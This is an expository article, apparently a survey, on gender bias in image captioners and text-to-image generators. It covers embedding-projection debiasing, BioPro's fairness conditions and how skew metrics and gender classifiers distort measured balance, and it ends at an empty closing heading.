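# Removing gender bias from image captioners and from text-to-image generators: neutral words, gendered images and the skew left after projection

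## How captioners and image generators represent gender

An image captioner writes a description of an image, and a text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Developers train both on very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web. Both learn associations between gender and things that have no necessary connection to it, such as occupations, clothes and sports. For example, a captioner may describe a distant skier as "a man" even if nobody could make out the skier's face, and a generator may draw a man nearly every time someone asks for a surgeon.

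One way to correct gender bias is to leave the model itself unchanged and edit the numbers that represent its input. Researchers find the part of those numbers that varies with gender, remove it, and run the model on what remains. This helps captioners more than generators, because a captioner can write "person", while a generated picture of a person nearly always looks like a man or a woman. The details depend on how each kind of model turns its input into output.

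### From an image to a caption

A captioner has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. In the common design that Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, say 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called an embedding. A model can also have embeddings for whole images, texts and pieces of text. The encoder then revises each square's embedding using all the others, so that the embedding for a patch of red cloth comes to reflect that the cloth is part of a hat on somebody's head.

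The language model takes in these embeddings and writes the caption one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. It then either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the caption, and repeats. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the steps:

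p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the image embeddings and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens. Gender usually enters the caption at one or two of these steps. Suppose the caption so far is "A", and the next word is "man" with probability 0.5, "person" with 0.3 and "woman" with 0.1 (invented numbers). A model that always picks the most likely word writes "man". If an edit to the embeddings lowers "man" to 0.35 and raises "person" to 0.45, the same model writes "person", so a fairly small shift in probability can change the caption from gendered to neutral.

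LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that can caption images and answer questions about them, follows this plan. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes its three parts: CLIP's image encoder, a language model, and a two-layer connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

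A captioner computes probabilities for the next word before it picks one, so researchers can measure its gender bias directly. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the model a picture of someone at work and the opening words "The [occupation] and", then compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds up the probabilities separately for fixed lists of masculine and feminine words. It also scores how strongly ten captioners associate each of 79 visual concepts with one gender. Nine of the ten associated a tie with men, and the tenth scored close to zero. Seven associated cake with women and three with men. Much, but not all, of the bias is therefore common to models from different developers.

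### From a prompt to an image

A generator starts with a text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings. Stable Diffusion 3, for instance, combines CLIP embeddings, which give a coarse summary of the whole prompt, with the output of a second encoder called T5, which keeps more of the detail, as Holderrieth and Erives (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*. The picture itself begins as an array of random numbers, something like the static on an untuned television. A neural network then changes the array in many small steps until it is an image. In the simplest version each step is

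X(t + h) = X(t) + h · u(X(t), t, y)

where X(t) is the unfinished image at time t, h is the size of the step, y is the prompt's embedding, and u is the network's output, which gives the direction in which every number in the array should move. The time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image). The prompt's embedding enters at every step, so an edit to that embedding can influence the picture from the outset.

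Most current generators do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, is one of them. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), its network processes text tokens and image tokens together through a long series of layers, then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens into a picture.

In models of this type, the only randomness is in the starting noise, which a single number, the seed, determines. Repeating a prompt with the same seed gives the same picture, but changing the seed changes the face and the room, and possibly the person's gender. Holderrieth and Erives therefore treat generation as sampling. When asked for a dog, the generator draws from a distribution in which some images are more likely than others, and they point out that no single image is the best one.

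We can learn almost nothing about a generator's gender bias from one picture of a male doctor, because a perfectly balanced generator would produce such a picture half the time. Researchers have to count men and women across many seeds to detect a skew. They can also reuse seeds to test the effect of editing a prompt's embedding. If they generate images with seeds 0 to 7, edit the embedding, and generate again with the same eight seeds, any difference between the two sets comes from the edit.

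### The gender direction

Embeddings are lists of numbers, so we can measure the distance between two of them or subtract one from another. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) uses this property with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting the second embedding from the first should largely cancel whatever stands for doctors and photographs, leaving the change that gender makes.

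A single pair of male and female prompts is a poor guide to how a model represents gender, because words have several uses. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can mean exempting somebody from a new rule. The usual remedy is to collect many pairs (male and female engineers, teachers, nurses and so on), subtract within each pair, and find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the differences. Those directions span the gender subspace. If one direction is enough, it is called the gender direction. The same method works for a captioner, using pairs of images instead of prompts.

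### Projection

Projection deletes from an embedding its component along the gender subspace and keeps the rest. Let U be a matrix whose columns are the directions of the subspace, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The projection matrix is then

P = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any embedding as it was. Multiplying an embedding x by Uᵀ measures how far x extends along each gender direction. Multiplying the result by U turns those measurements back into a piece of the embedding, and the subtraction takes that piece away.

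Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for gender (positive for male, negative for female) and the second for medicine. If "a photo of a male doctor" is (2, 5) and "a photo of a female doctor" is (−2, 5), their difference is (4, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that "a photo of a doctor" is (1, 5), a little towards the male side. Multiplying it by UUᵀ gives its gender component, (1, 0), and multiplying it by P removes that component, leaving (0, 5).

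Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gender direction involves all of them. Removing it therefore requires a matrix, because setting one number to zero would not be enough. The differences from separate pairs are also not exactly parallel, so a real projection leaves traces of gender that the toy example does not.

In the example, the male doctor and the female doctor also end up at (0, 5), so a user who asked for one of them in particular would lose that part of the request. The formula determines only the embedding's position, and what the rest of the model produces from it depends on the model's training.

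The method comes from work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) derived a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he". They removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother". Schmidt, whom they credit with working independently, had proposed a simpler version that removed gender from the embeddings altogether.

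### Neutral and explicit inputs

Captioners and generators need a similar division between what to edit and what to spare. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits neutral inputs and spares explicit ones. A neutral input is an image that doesn't reveal the subject's gender, perhaps because the person has their back to the camera, or a prompt that names no gender. An explicit input is an image or prompt that makes gender clear, which captioners and generators should preserve.

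A neutral example for captioning is a photograph of a skateboarder on a ramp, in a blue shirt and a red hat. Without projection, LLaVA-1.5 describes "a young man". After projection, it writes "a person" and still mentions the shirt, hat and ramp. The explicit example is a photograph of a woman in a coat and scarf talking on her phone, and projection leaves its caption unchanged. For generators, the prompt "a photo of a person who works as a doctor" is neutral and should give a mix of men and women over many seeds, whereas "a photo of a female doctor" is explicit and should give a woman each time.

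Gendered prompts are fairly easy to identify, because a list of gendered words covers most cases if it includes words like "waitress" and "king" as well as "male" and "female". Photographs are harder to classify because hair, clothes and posture suggest gender without settling it, and captioners rely on these hints. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, note that captioners tend to associate athletes with men and long hair with women. Their method, which is related to projection, replaces the most gender-dependent numbers in an embedding with average values from ambiguous examples. It changed one captioner's "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water". The new caption also omits the wetsuit, a small sign that gender does not always separate cleanly from the rest of the scene.

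### Who is harmed

A caption that calls a woman "he" misgenders her. *ProText* (2026) defines misgendering as referring to a person with gendered language that does not match their gender identity, an act that marginalises people and undermines their sense of self. A captioner can misgender someone even when the image contains the right information, or because a stereotype filled a gap. In the second case, a neutral word would have avoided the harm with almost no downside. Common scoring rules reflect this. Jung and colleagues, for example, count a caption as an error if it names the wrong gender but not if it says "person".

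A generated picture usually depicts no particular person who could be misdescribed, so the harm falls on groups, which the output as a whole either stereotypes or leaves out. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) show sets of images in which every accountant from Stable Cascade and every surgeon from Stable Diffusion XL is a man. Men can also be left out. DALL-E 3 produced only female data scientists, and more women than men in most of the cases they tried, possibly because OpenAI's system was rewriting their prompts before generating the images. A generator can also fail an individual user more directly, by drawing a woman when the prompt asks for a male nurse.

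### Two perceived genders

Nearly all of this research measures perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or classifier infers from a picture. This may differ from a photographed person's gender identity, and a person who exists only in a generated image has no gender identity. Most studies also use only two categories. Chuang and colleagues say they used male and female because the existing literature and benchmarks commonly do. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) attributes its use of two categories to the limits of current classifiers, and acknowledges that this risks marginalising non-binary people. Often the labelling method itself allows only two answers. Jung and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, for example, both label generated images by asking another model, BLIP-2, "Does the person look like a male or a female?"

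Adding a "nonbinary" option changes little, at least with present tools. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the model InternVL2-8B to label 5,675,715 detected people, with "nonbinary" among the options. The model chose that label 332 times, or about six times in 100,000. The low count may reflect the labelling model's tendencies as much as the content of the generated images. The study also set aside 302,829 images of people in which nobody had a recognisable gender. In the sample that the researchers inspected, the figures were mostly in shadow, covered up, tiny or blurred, and some images showed only body parts or infants.

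## What a fair output is when a neutral word exists and when it does not

A fair caption for a neutral image avoids gendered words, while a fair generator given a neutral prompt produces images of men and women about equally often. Lin and colleagues state both requirements as formal conditions for their method, BioPro.

### BioPro's conditions

Let x̃ be the embedding of a neutral image after editing, and let w be a gendered word such as "man" or "female". The condition for captions is

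P(w | x̃) ≈ 0

Now let t̃ be the edited embedding of a neutral prompt. The condition for generated pictures is

P(male | t̃) / P(female | t̃) ≈ 1

where the two probabilities are the chances that a classifier labels the generated person male or female.

Explicit inputs have a condition of their own, which is the same for both tasks. The probability of the correct gender after the edit, divided by the probability before it, should be close to 1. If a captioner wrote "woman" with probability 0.8 for a photograph of a woman, it should still do so with a probability of about 0.8. (This preserves the base model's mistakes too. A captioner that used the right word only half the time would satisfy the condition by carrying on as before.)

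Finally, the edited embedding has to stay within a small distance of the original, whether the input is neutral or explicit, to protect other content such as objects and actions. But the limit applies to the embedding, not the finished caption or picture, so a small edit could still remove detail from a caption, like the wetsuit that disappeared in Jung and colleagues' example.

Lin and colleagues call this approach as a whole difference-aware fairness. The idea comes from work on text-only language models by Angelina Wang and others, who argued that treating every group identically can be unfair because some differences are legitimate. For instance, a medical description may need to be specific to one gender.

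### One caption, many pictures

It makes sense to check captions for gendered words one at a time. If a captioner wrote "man" for a random half of its ambiguous photographs and "woman" for the rest, its captions would be balanced, but about half of them would be wrong about somebody. Nobody can misgender a generated person, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out, so pictures made from a neutral prompt can only be skewed as a set, which we can measure by the ratio of men to women.

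Researchers haven't always required a neutral word. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, trained a captioner called Equalizer partly on photographs in which they had covered the person with a patch of average colour. For these photographs they penalised the difference between the probability of "woman" and the probability of "man". A captioner that gives each word 0.5 and one that gives both words 0 and writes "person" both avoid the penalty, but only the second would satisfy BioPro's condition.

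Burns and colleagues preferred neutral words when gender wasn't obvious and didn't count them as errors. Equalizer's captions gave women the wrong gender 13.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for an ordinary captioner trained on the same photographs. The share of women's captions with no gendered word rose from 19.6% to 29.6%. For men, the share of captions with the correct gender fell from 75.1% to 59.0%, and neutral wording accounted for nearly all of the drop. Under BioPro's condition for explicit inputs, that loss would count as a failure wherever the man's gender was plain to see. Equalizer's penalty also didn't fully achieve the balance it was meant to produce. When the researchers covered the person in each photograph, Equalizer still used male words about twice as often as female ones.

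For generators, a ratio near 1 is a fairly weak standard because it doesn't measure what the men and women are doing. A generator could draw fifty men working and fifty women posing and still satisfy BioPro's ratio exactly. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked several generators for a man and a woman in the same job, using the same seed for both. In the examples they show, the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an earlier debiasing method, left the women posing or idle even when the researchers told it which differences to correct.

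### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers shows why removing gender from an embedding helps a captioner more than a generator. Suppose that a captioner is about to write a word for the person in a picture, and that it has three candidates with these scores:

- man: 0.5 + g
- woman: 0 − g
- person: 1

Here g is the gender component of the embedding, positive for male. The 0.5 stands for a preference for "man" that doesn't depend on g, such as a captioner might acquire from a training set with more men in it. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

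p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For the generator, we keep the same scores but delete "person". This is a simplification, since a real generator settles the gender of the figure over many steps rather than by choosing between two labels. The table gives the results for three values of g: 1.5 (the original embedding), 0 (after a perfect projection) and −0.25 (slightly on the female side).

| Model | g | Man | Woman | Person |
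|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | 1.5 | 71.5% | 2.2% | 26.3% |
| Captioner | 0 | 30.7% | 18.6% | 50.6% |
| Captioner | −0.25 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 51.4% |
| Generator | 1.5 | 97.1% | 2.9% | – |
| Generator | 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| Generator | −0.25 | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |

A captioner that always picks the likeliest word switches from "man" to "person" when projection removes g. It switches as soon as g falls below 0.5, so even a crude projection would be enough. The remaining preference for "man" no longer affects the caption because "person" is now likelier than either gendered word.

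This depends on "person" already being a strong candidate. If its score were 0 instead of 1, the captioner would still write "man" after a perfect projection. It also depends on how the captioner picks words. One that samples from the probabilities would still use a gendered word 49% of the time, far above BioPro's target of 0. Changing g further hardly helps, because the combined probability of "man" and "woman" never falls below 48.6%. To get it under 2%, we would have to raise the score of "person" to about 5.

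Projection reduces the share of men in the generator's pictures from 97% to 62%. The embedding is now neutral, but the scores for men and women are still 0.5 and 0, and because the generator has no neutral third option, that difference skews the pictures towards men. The scores are equal when 0.5 + g = −g, which gives g = −0.25. To balance the output, the edit therefore has to go past neutral and push the embedding slightly towards women. The same push barely helps the captioner, where it raises "person" from 50.6% to 51.4%.

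### Must a picture of a person show a gender?

All this assumes that a generator has no third option, as Lin and colleagues do on the grounds that generated images "must exhibit gender attributes". Yet their own captioning experiments include photographs in which nobody can tell the subject's gender. The photographs come from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. Of those that Lin and colleagues use, 3,410 (24%) are labelled "unsure" and 10,780 are labelled with a definite gender. Some of the "unsure" photographs show people from behind, and others show people who are partly hidden.

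Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) collected the labels for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* by hiring online workers to judge 28,315 people in COCO photographs, with three workers for each person. They had already excluded anyone who took up less than 5,500 pixels, about a 74-by-74 square. Even so, 26.6% of the people were labelled "unsure", and the workers reached no consensus on another 2.2%. Contradictory answers were most common for children, people with hidden faces, and people who didn't fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

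A photograph can therefore leave gender open, and in principle so can a generated picture. Philosophers have asked more generally how unspecific a picture can be. According to *Explaining Depiction*, a picture can't show something as simply a table. It has to add details, perhaps three legs and a square top. But no picture specifies every property of what it shows. By the same reasoning, a picture of a doctor has to add details that the word "doctor" leaves out, perhaps a white coat, a posture and a corridor, but gender need not be one of them.

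Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, propose two ways for a generator to handle what a prompt leaves out. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", is to make the picture as unspecific as the prompt. For example, the generator could show a figure facing away from the viewer, draw a stick figure, or blur details the prompt doesn't mention. The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to produce a set of pictures covering the possible interpretations. BioPro's rule for captions resembles the first strategy, and its rule for generators resembles the second.

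Hutchinson and colleagues think diversity will usually be easier to achieve than ambiguity, since many ambiguities of language have no visual counterpart. They also point out that a generator can combine the two. Asked for "a boss", it could return a range of faces along with some stick figures and some people whose features are obscured. BioPro's ratio would allow this because it excludes pictures without a readable gender. For the same reason, it would allow 98 doctors seen from behind plus one man and one woman.

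### How often generators leave gender open

Current generators seldom use this freedom when the prompt names an occupation. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) generated 15,000 pictures of hospital staff with six recent models, sorted them by hand and found no androgynous figures. Most of the people had pronounced sex characteristics, and surgical masks and head coverings rarely obscured the visual cues. When they did, a majority vote decided the label.

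An older experiment gave similar results. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, asked three generators for portraits of people with various traits ("a portrait of a friendly person") and labelled 408 pictures from each. At least one of the three labellers saw no cues to gender in 6% of the pictures from Midjourney, 6% from Stable Diffusion and none from DALL-E 2. In the ambiguous pictures, the subject might face away or be blurred, or an object might cover the face. However, the word "portrait" implies a visible face, and Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts discouraged ambiguity.

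The choice of prompt seems to matter a good deal. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers prompts about occupations, activities, places and objects, with hundreds of thousands of pictures in each group. The researchers kept a picture only if it showed people of one recognisable gender. If fewer than half of a model's pictures for a prompt passed, they dropped all of that model's pictures for the prompt. From their counts, 94% of the occupation pictures survived, compared with 76% for places, 64% for objects and 62% for activities. Many of the rejected pictures contained no people or a mixture of men and women, so these figures only put an upper limit on the share of ambiguous pictures. That limit is 6% for occupations, the kind of prompt that Lin and colleagues use, and much higher for the other groups.

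The language of the prompt also affects how often a generated person is labelled neither male nor female. In *Beyond Content* (2025), which covers 28,800 pictures, the label "neither" applied to about 0.4% of pictures from English prompts, 2.5% from Chinese prompts and 5.1% from prompts in German, Russian or Italian, whose nouns have grammatical gender. For Italian alone the rate was 8.9%, against 0.2% for the English prompts in the same comparison. "Neither" may include some botched pictures along with androgynous people, but a rate that can change this much with the language of the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generated person must look male or female.

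Researchers often treat pictures of ambiguous gender as defects. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* reports that people could not determine the gender in 12.48% of 6,000 pictures from three generators. These include pictures with several people or none, and a clear view of somebody's back, which one generator produced when asked for an ambitious person. The paper classes them all as "low quality" and excludes them. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) reports a few people with a mix of male and female features in pictures from DALL-E and FLUX, and attributes them to generator errors. That may well be right for those pictures. But if every ambiguous picture counts as a defect, we can never credit a generator for leaving gender unspecified, which is what we want from a captioner.

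### Would ambiguous pictures be fairer?

A generator that drew everyone from behind would not be very useful, because someone who asks for a photograph of a doctor generally wants to see a face. It would also do little for women's visibility, since viewers could not recognise anyone in the pictures as a woman.

Another problem is that viewers may assume a gender they can't see. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) gives examples from COCO's human-written captions. For one snowboarder whose gender isn't visible, two of the five captions use male words, two use female words and one uses only "snowboarder". For a child, two captions say "boy", two say "girl" and one says "child". In other photographs the caption writers agree on a gender although nothing in the picture rules out the other one, apparently because the scene suggests it. If viewers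 do the same with generated pictures, many will assume that a surgeon seen from behind is a man. The neutral picture would then leave the stereotype intact, while a picture of a female surgeon would not.

These captions also show that people often use gendered words even when a neutral one is available. Burns and colleagues counted over 200,000 words for people in COCO's training captions, and more than half of them were gendered. Where annotators guessed a person's gender, captioners trained on their text learn to guess too.

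### Non-binary people

Ambiguity is different from being non-binary. A non-binary person can look masculine, feminine or androgynous, and a man's gender may be unclear in a photo taken from behind. Fraser and colleagues partly accounted for this by giving their labellers separate options for a person who looks gender-neutral and for a picture with no information about gender. They found only a few people who fell between male and female.

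A neutral caption serves non-binary people fairly well, because "a person on a skateboard" is true of anyone on a skateboard. BioPro's ratio for generators does less for them, because a generator can satisfy it perfectly without drawing anyone who looks neither male nor female. Recent work such as *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) still uses the usual two-category labels, which also leave these people out.

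Adding a third category to the ratio would raise questions such as what a non-binary person is supposed to look like and who decides. *A Large Scale Analysis* kept to two categories partly on the grounds that generators don't produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender. But no feature does so reliably in real life, and a generator that invented one would create a new stereotype. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) may offer a better starting point. It studies how generators depict trans, non-binary and other non-cisgender people, and also considers how those people would like generators to represent them.

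### Necessity or habit

The evidence suggests that image generators tend to show a person's gender even though a picture doesn't have to. Photographs often leave gender open, and generated pictures occasionally do, at a rate that varies with the prompt. Lin and colleagues' premise that generated pictures show gender is still a good approximation for "a photo of a person who works as a doctor", because generators respond to prompts like this almost exclusively with people who look like men or women.

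If we give the toy generator a third option, "gender not visible", with a score of −1.9, it accounts for about 2% of pictures at first. Setting g to 0 raises that to about 5%. Men then appear in 59% of all pictures and women in 36%, which is hardly more balanced than without the third option. A neutral option helps the captioner because it is common enough to become the most likely choice once the gendered words lose their advantage. In the generator it is too rare for that, so most of the share that projection takes from men goes to women, though not enough to make the two equal.

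## What counts as balanced and how skew is counted

Researchers measure balance with several formulas. For generators, every formula starts from a count of men and women among the pictures for each prompt, so you can usually convert one score into another. Captions need other measures because a caption can leave gender out.

### Counting men and women

Jung and colleagues define Skew as the share of pictures that show the more frequent gender, averaged over occupations:

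Skew = (1/|P|) Σₚ max(N_male, N_female) / C

Here |P| is the number of occupations, the two N's are the numbers of men and women pictured for occupation p, and C is the number of pictures per prompt. If nine of ten pictured doctors are men and seven of ten pictured nurses are women, Skew is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2, or 80%. With ten pictures for each of 83 occupations, Stable Diffusion XL scored 83.25%.

Skew is calculated from whichever gender's count is larger, so it doesn't show which gender is overrepresented. A generator that goes from 90% men to 90% women after debiasing still scores 90%. Lin and colleagues report male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations separately, but both figures still use the larger count and so have the same problem.

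Chuang and colleagues instead measure the distance between the observed shares and equal shares, which they call the discrepancy. For two genders it is

D = √((p_male − ½)² + (p_female − ½)²) = √2 × |p_male − ½|

The two gender shares add up to 1, so both are equally far from one half, and D simplifies to √2 times that distance. D runs from 0 (balanced) to about 0.71 (all one gender). Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 0.472 over 80 occupations. Dividing by √2 gives an average distance of 0.334 from one half, so the majority gender's share averaged about 83%.

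Jung and colleagues object that this measure can hide bias. If a generator draws only women as nurses and dancers and only men as doctors and engineers, the overall shares are equal and D is 0. The objection applies only if the occupations are pooled before D is calculated. Chuang and colleagues report a spread of 0.225 around their average, which suggests that they calculated D for each occupation separately.

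*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* uses the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, again averaged over prompts. If every picture has a readable gender, this equals 2 × Skew − 1. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.907 on 40 occupations, equivalent to a Skew of about 95%. The same generator scored 83% with Jung and colleagues, so the choice of occupations, prompt wording and labelling method can change the score as much as many debiasing methods do.

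### Why a fair generator does not score 50%

Suppose a generator is perfectly fair, so that each picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman. With two pictures per prompt, half of the prompts will give one of each (a majority share of 50%) and the other half will give two of the same (100%). Skew will average 75%. More pictures reduce the problem but never remove it, because chance nearly always puts one gender ahead. For an even number of pictures C, the expected score of a fair generator is

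½ + (C choose C/2) / 2^(C+1)

or roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√C. The table compares this with the expected scores of generators that draw men 60% or 90% of the time for every occupation.

| Pictures per prompt | 50% men | 60% men | 90% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 62.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.1% | 90.0% |

Jung and colleagues use ten pictures per prompt and Lin and colleagues use 100, so their scores aren't comparable. A fair generator would score about 62% in the first study, which is worse than a generator that produces 60% men would score in the second. The distortion is largest when a generator is nearly fair, as it should be after successful debiasing. Ten pictures per prompt also make it hard to tell a fair generator from one that produces 60% men, because their expected scores differ by 2.4 points and a fair generator's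 score would typically vary by about 1 point by chance, even with 83 occupations.

Sample size also complicates comparisons within a study. For their 20 test occupations, Chuang and colleagues measured a discrepancy of 0.412 (a majority share of 79%) using a classifier on 100 pictures per occupation, and 0.472 (83%) using human labellers on 25. By chance, a fair generator would show a majority share of about 54% with 100 pictures and 58% with 25, so some of the gap may come from the smaller sample, although the effect is weaker for strongly skewed occupations.

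### Scoring captions

Lin and colleagues score a captioner by the share of its captions that contain a gendered word. They calculate this bias rate separately for neutral images (BRₙ) and explicit images (BRₑ), then combine the two:

CBR = √(BRₙ² + (BRₑ − BRₑ,base)²)

BRₑ,base is the rate for explicit images before debiasing, and a lower composite is better. The unedited LLaVA-1.5 used gendered words for 36.22% of neutral images and 80.27% of explicit ones, so its composite is 36.22. Lin and colleagues also tried telling the model not to assign a gender to ambiguous people. One version of this instruction cut the neutral rate to 16.34%, but also cut the explicit rate to 54.92%. The resulting composite is √(16.34² + 25.35²) = 30.16, a fairly small improvement.

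This composite can't detect a wrong gender. BRₑ counts any gendered word, so a captioner that called every man a woman and every woman a man would keep the same score, even though Lin and colleagues' formal condition requires the correct gender.

Jung and colleagues do measure such mistakes. Their mismatch rate is the share of outputs whose gender contradicts the input, and their composite adds a penalty for treating men and women differently:

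MR_C = √(MR_O² + (MR_F − MR_M)²)

MR_O is the overall rate, and MR_F and MR_M are the rates for women and men. If a captioner gets 3% of women and 3% of men wrong, the composite is 3. If it gets 6% of women and no men wrong, the overall rate is still 3% (with equal numbers of each), but the composite is 6.7.

Jung and colleagues use the same formula for pictures from explicit prompts. When they applied an older debiasing method called DeAR to Stable Diffusion XL, the generator drew almost everyone as the same gender. The overall mismatch rate was 44.64%, the rates for men and women differed by 89.28 points, and the composite was 99.81. The composite is not a percentage, and it could reach about 112 if every prompt for one gender failed.

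Jung and colleagues don't count neutral words as errors, so a captioner that always wrote "person" would get a perfect 0 on their composite. The same captioner would get 80.27 on Lin and colleagues' composite, far worse than LLaVA-1.5 gets without debiasing. Jung and colleagues also allow neutral words when they score caption quality. They compare each caption with both the human-written caption and a gender-neutral version of it, and keep the better score.

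### Pictures have no equivalent of "person"

Jung and colleagues don't make this allowance for generators, because their question to BLIP-2 (which Lin and colleagues also use) accepts only "male" or "female" as an answer. A captioner that replaces "man" with "person" in half of its captions after debiasing can only lower its mismatch rate. But if a debiased generator turns half of its male doctors away from the camera, BLIP-2 may still label them all male, which would leave Skew unchanged.

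Some of the measured difference between captioners and generators could therefore come from the scoring. The effect is probably small for now, because generators rarely produce people of ambiguous gender when the prompt names an occupation.

BLIP-2 sometimes fails to name a gender, but a missing answer is nearly useless as a sign that gender isn't visible. *Do Existing Testing Tools* asked it almost the same question about 6,000 pictures that two people had labelled. BLIP-2 named a gender for 62% of the pictures in which people couldn't determine one, and for 64% of those in which they could. Missing answers could also distort Skew, which divides by the total number of pictures. If BLIP-2 failed to answer for 36% of the pictures from an all-male generator, Skew would be only 64%. That can't have happened on a large scale in Lin and colleagues' tests, where the unedited FLUX.1-schnell scored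 98.5%.

Adding a third option doesn't necessarily work either. A detector called CLIP-Uncertain compares each picture with descriptions of a man, a woman and a person of uncertain gender. In the same tests, it filtered out 45% of the unreadable pictures but also 34% of the clear ones, and it correctly labelled only 37% of the women in the pictures it kept. People handle a third option better. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, three researchers could label a figure "unknown" but rarely needed to, and they agreed closely with each other.

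### Errors on clear pictures

Detectors also make mistakes when the gender is clear to people, and they make them more often with women. In *Do Existing Testing Tools*, BLIP-2 correctly identified the gender of 98.8% of men and 88.3% of women. The figures were 97.5% and 90.2% for CLIP, and 98.1% and 77.1% for the commercial service Face++.

Unequal error rates shift the point at which a generator appears balanced. If m is the true share of men, BLIP-2 will report a share of about

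0.988 × m + 0.117 × (1 − m)

since it mistakes 11.7% of women for men. A perfectly balanced generator would then seem to draw 55% men, and one that really drew 44% men would seem balanced. Anyone who adjusts a generator until BLIP-2 reports equal numbers may end up with a majority of women.

Some detectors have done better in newer tests. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked three of them on 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. CLIP and FairFace, a classifier trained on photographs of faces, identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, and DeepFace 93%. However, the paper took the correct labels from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and a generator may give people more obvious gender cues when the prompt specifies their gender.

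Other results suggest that a gender classifier's accuracy in one study may not hold in another. Chuang and colleagues rejected FairFace because it performed poorly on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that FairFace and DeepFace recognised at least 98.5% of generated male faces, whatever traits the faces were meant to show. For female faces, accuracy varied widely with the traits and the generator. A debiasing method that changes women's appearance could therefore change the measured share of women without changing the actual share.

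### Clues from the rest of the photograph

Tests on real photographs have a different problem, because men and women tend to appear in different scenes. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to predict gender without seeing the person. On COCO photographs, the classifiers were 76% accurate from a list of the objects and 61% accurate from the background alone, compared with 50% for random guessing.

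They then altered these details and measured bias again. For models that answer questions about images, they measured the difference between how often a model answers "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person is selfish. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed this gap by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. Slightly blurring the background of COCO photographs changed it by 166%. These large percentages partly reflect small starting values, but the alterations also changed which models ranked as least biased. With some objects hidden, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on one benchmark to the second most biased.

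Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting a model's sensitivity to these changes next to its bias score. They would trust a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% over one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the numbers as bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average change and α is a weight. But if Δ is written as a fraction, this formula gives the model they would trust the better score only when α is greater than 2. With α = 1, the less stable model scores better (0.045 against 0.055).

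They didn't test captions, though COCO is also the usual source of photographs for captioning studies. Their criticism probably matters most for comparisons between men and women, such as the second term in Jung and colleagues' composite. It is less of a problem for the rate of gendered words on neutral images, which is meant to count mistakes such as writing "man" because the image contains a skateboard.

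### Equal shares, real shares or the user's choice

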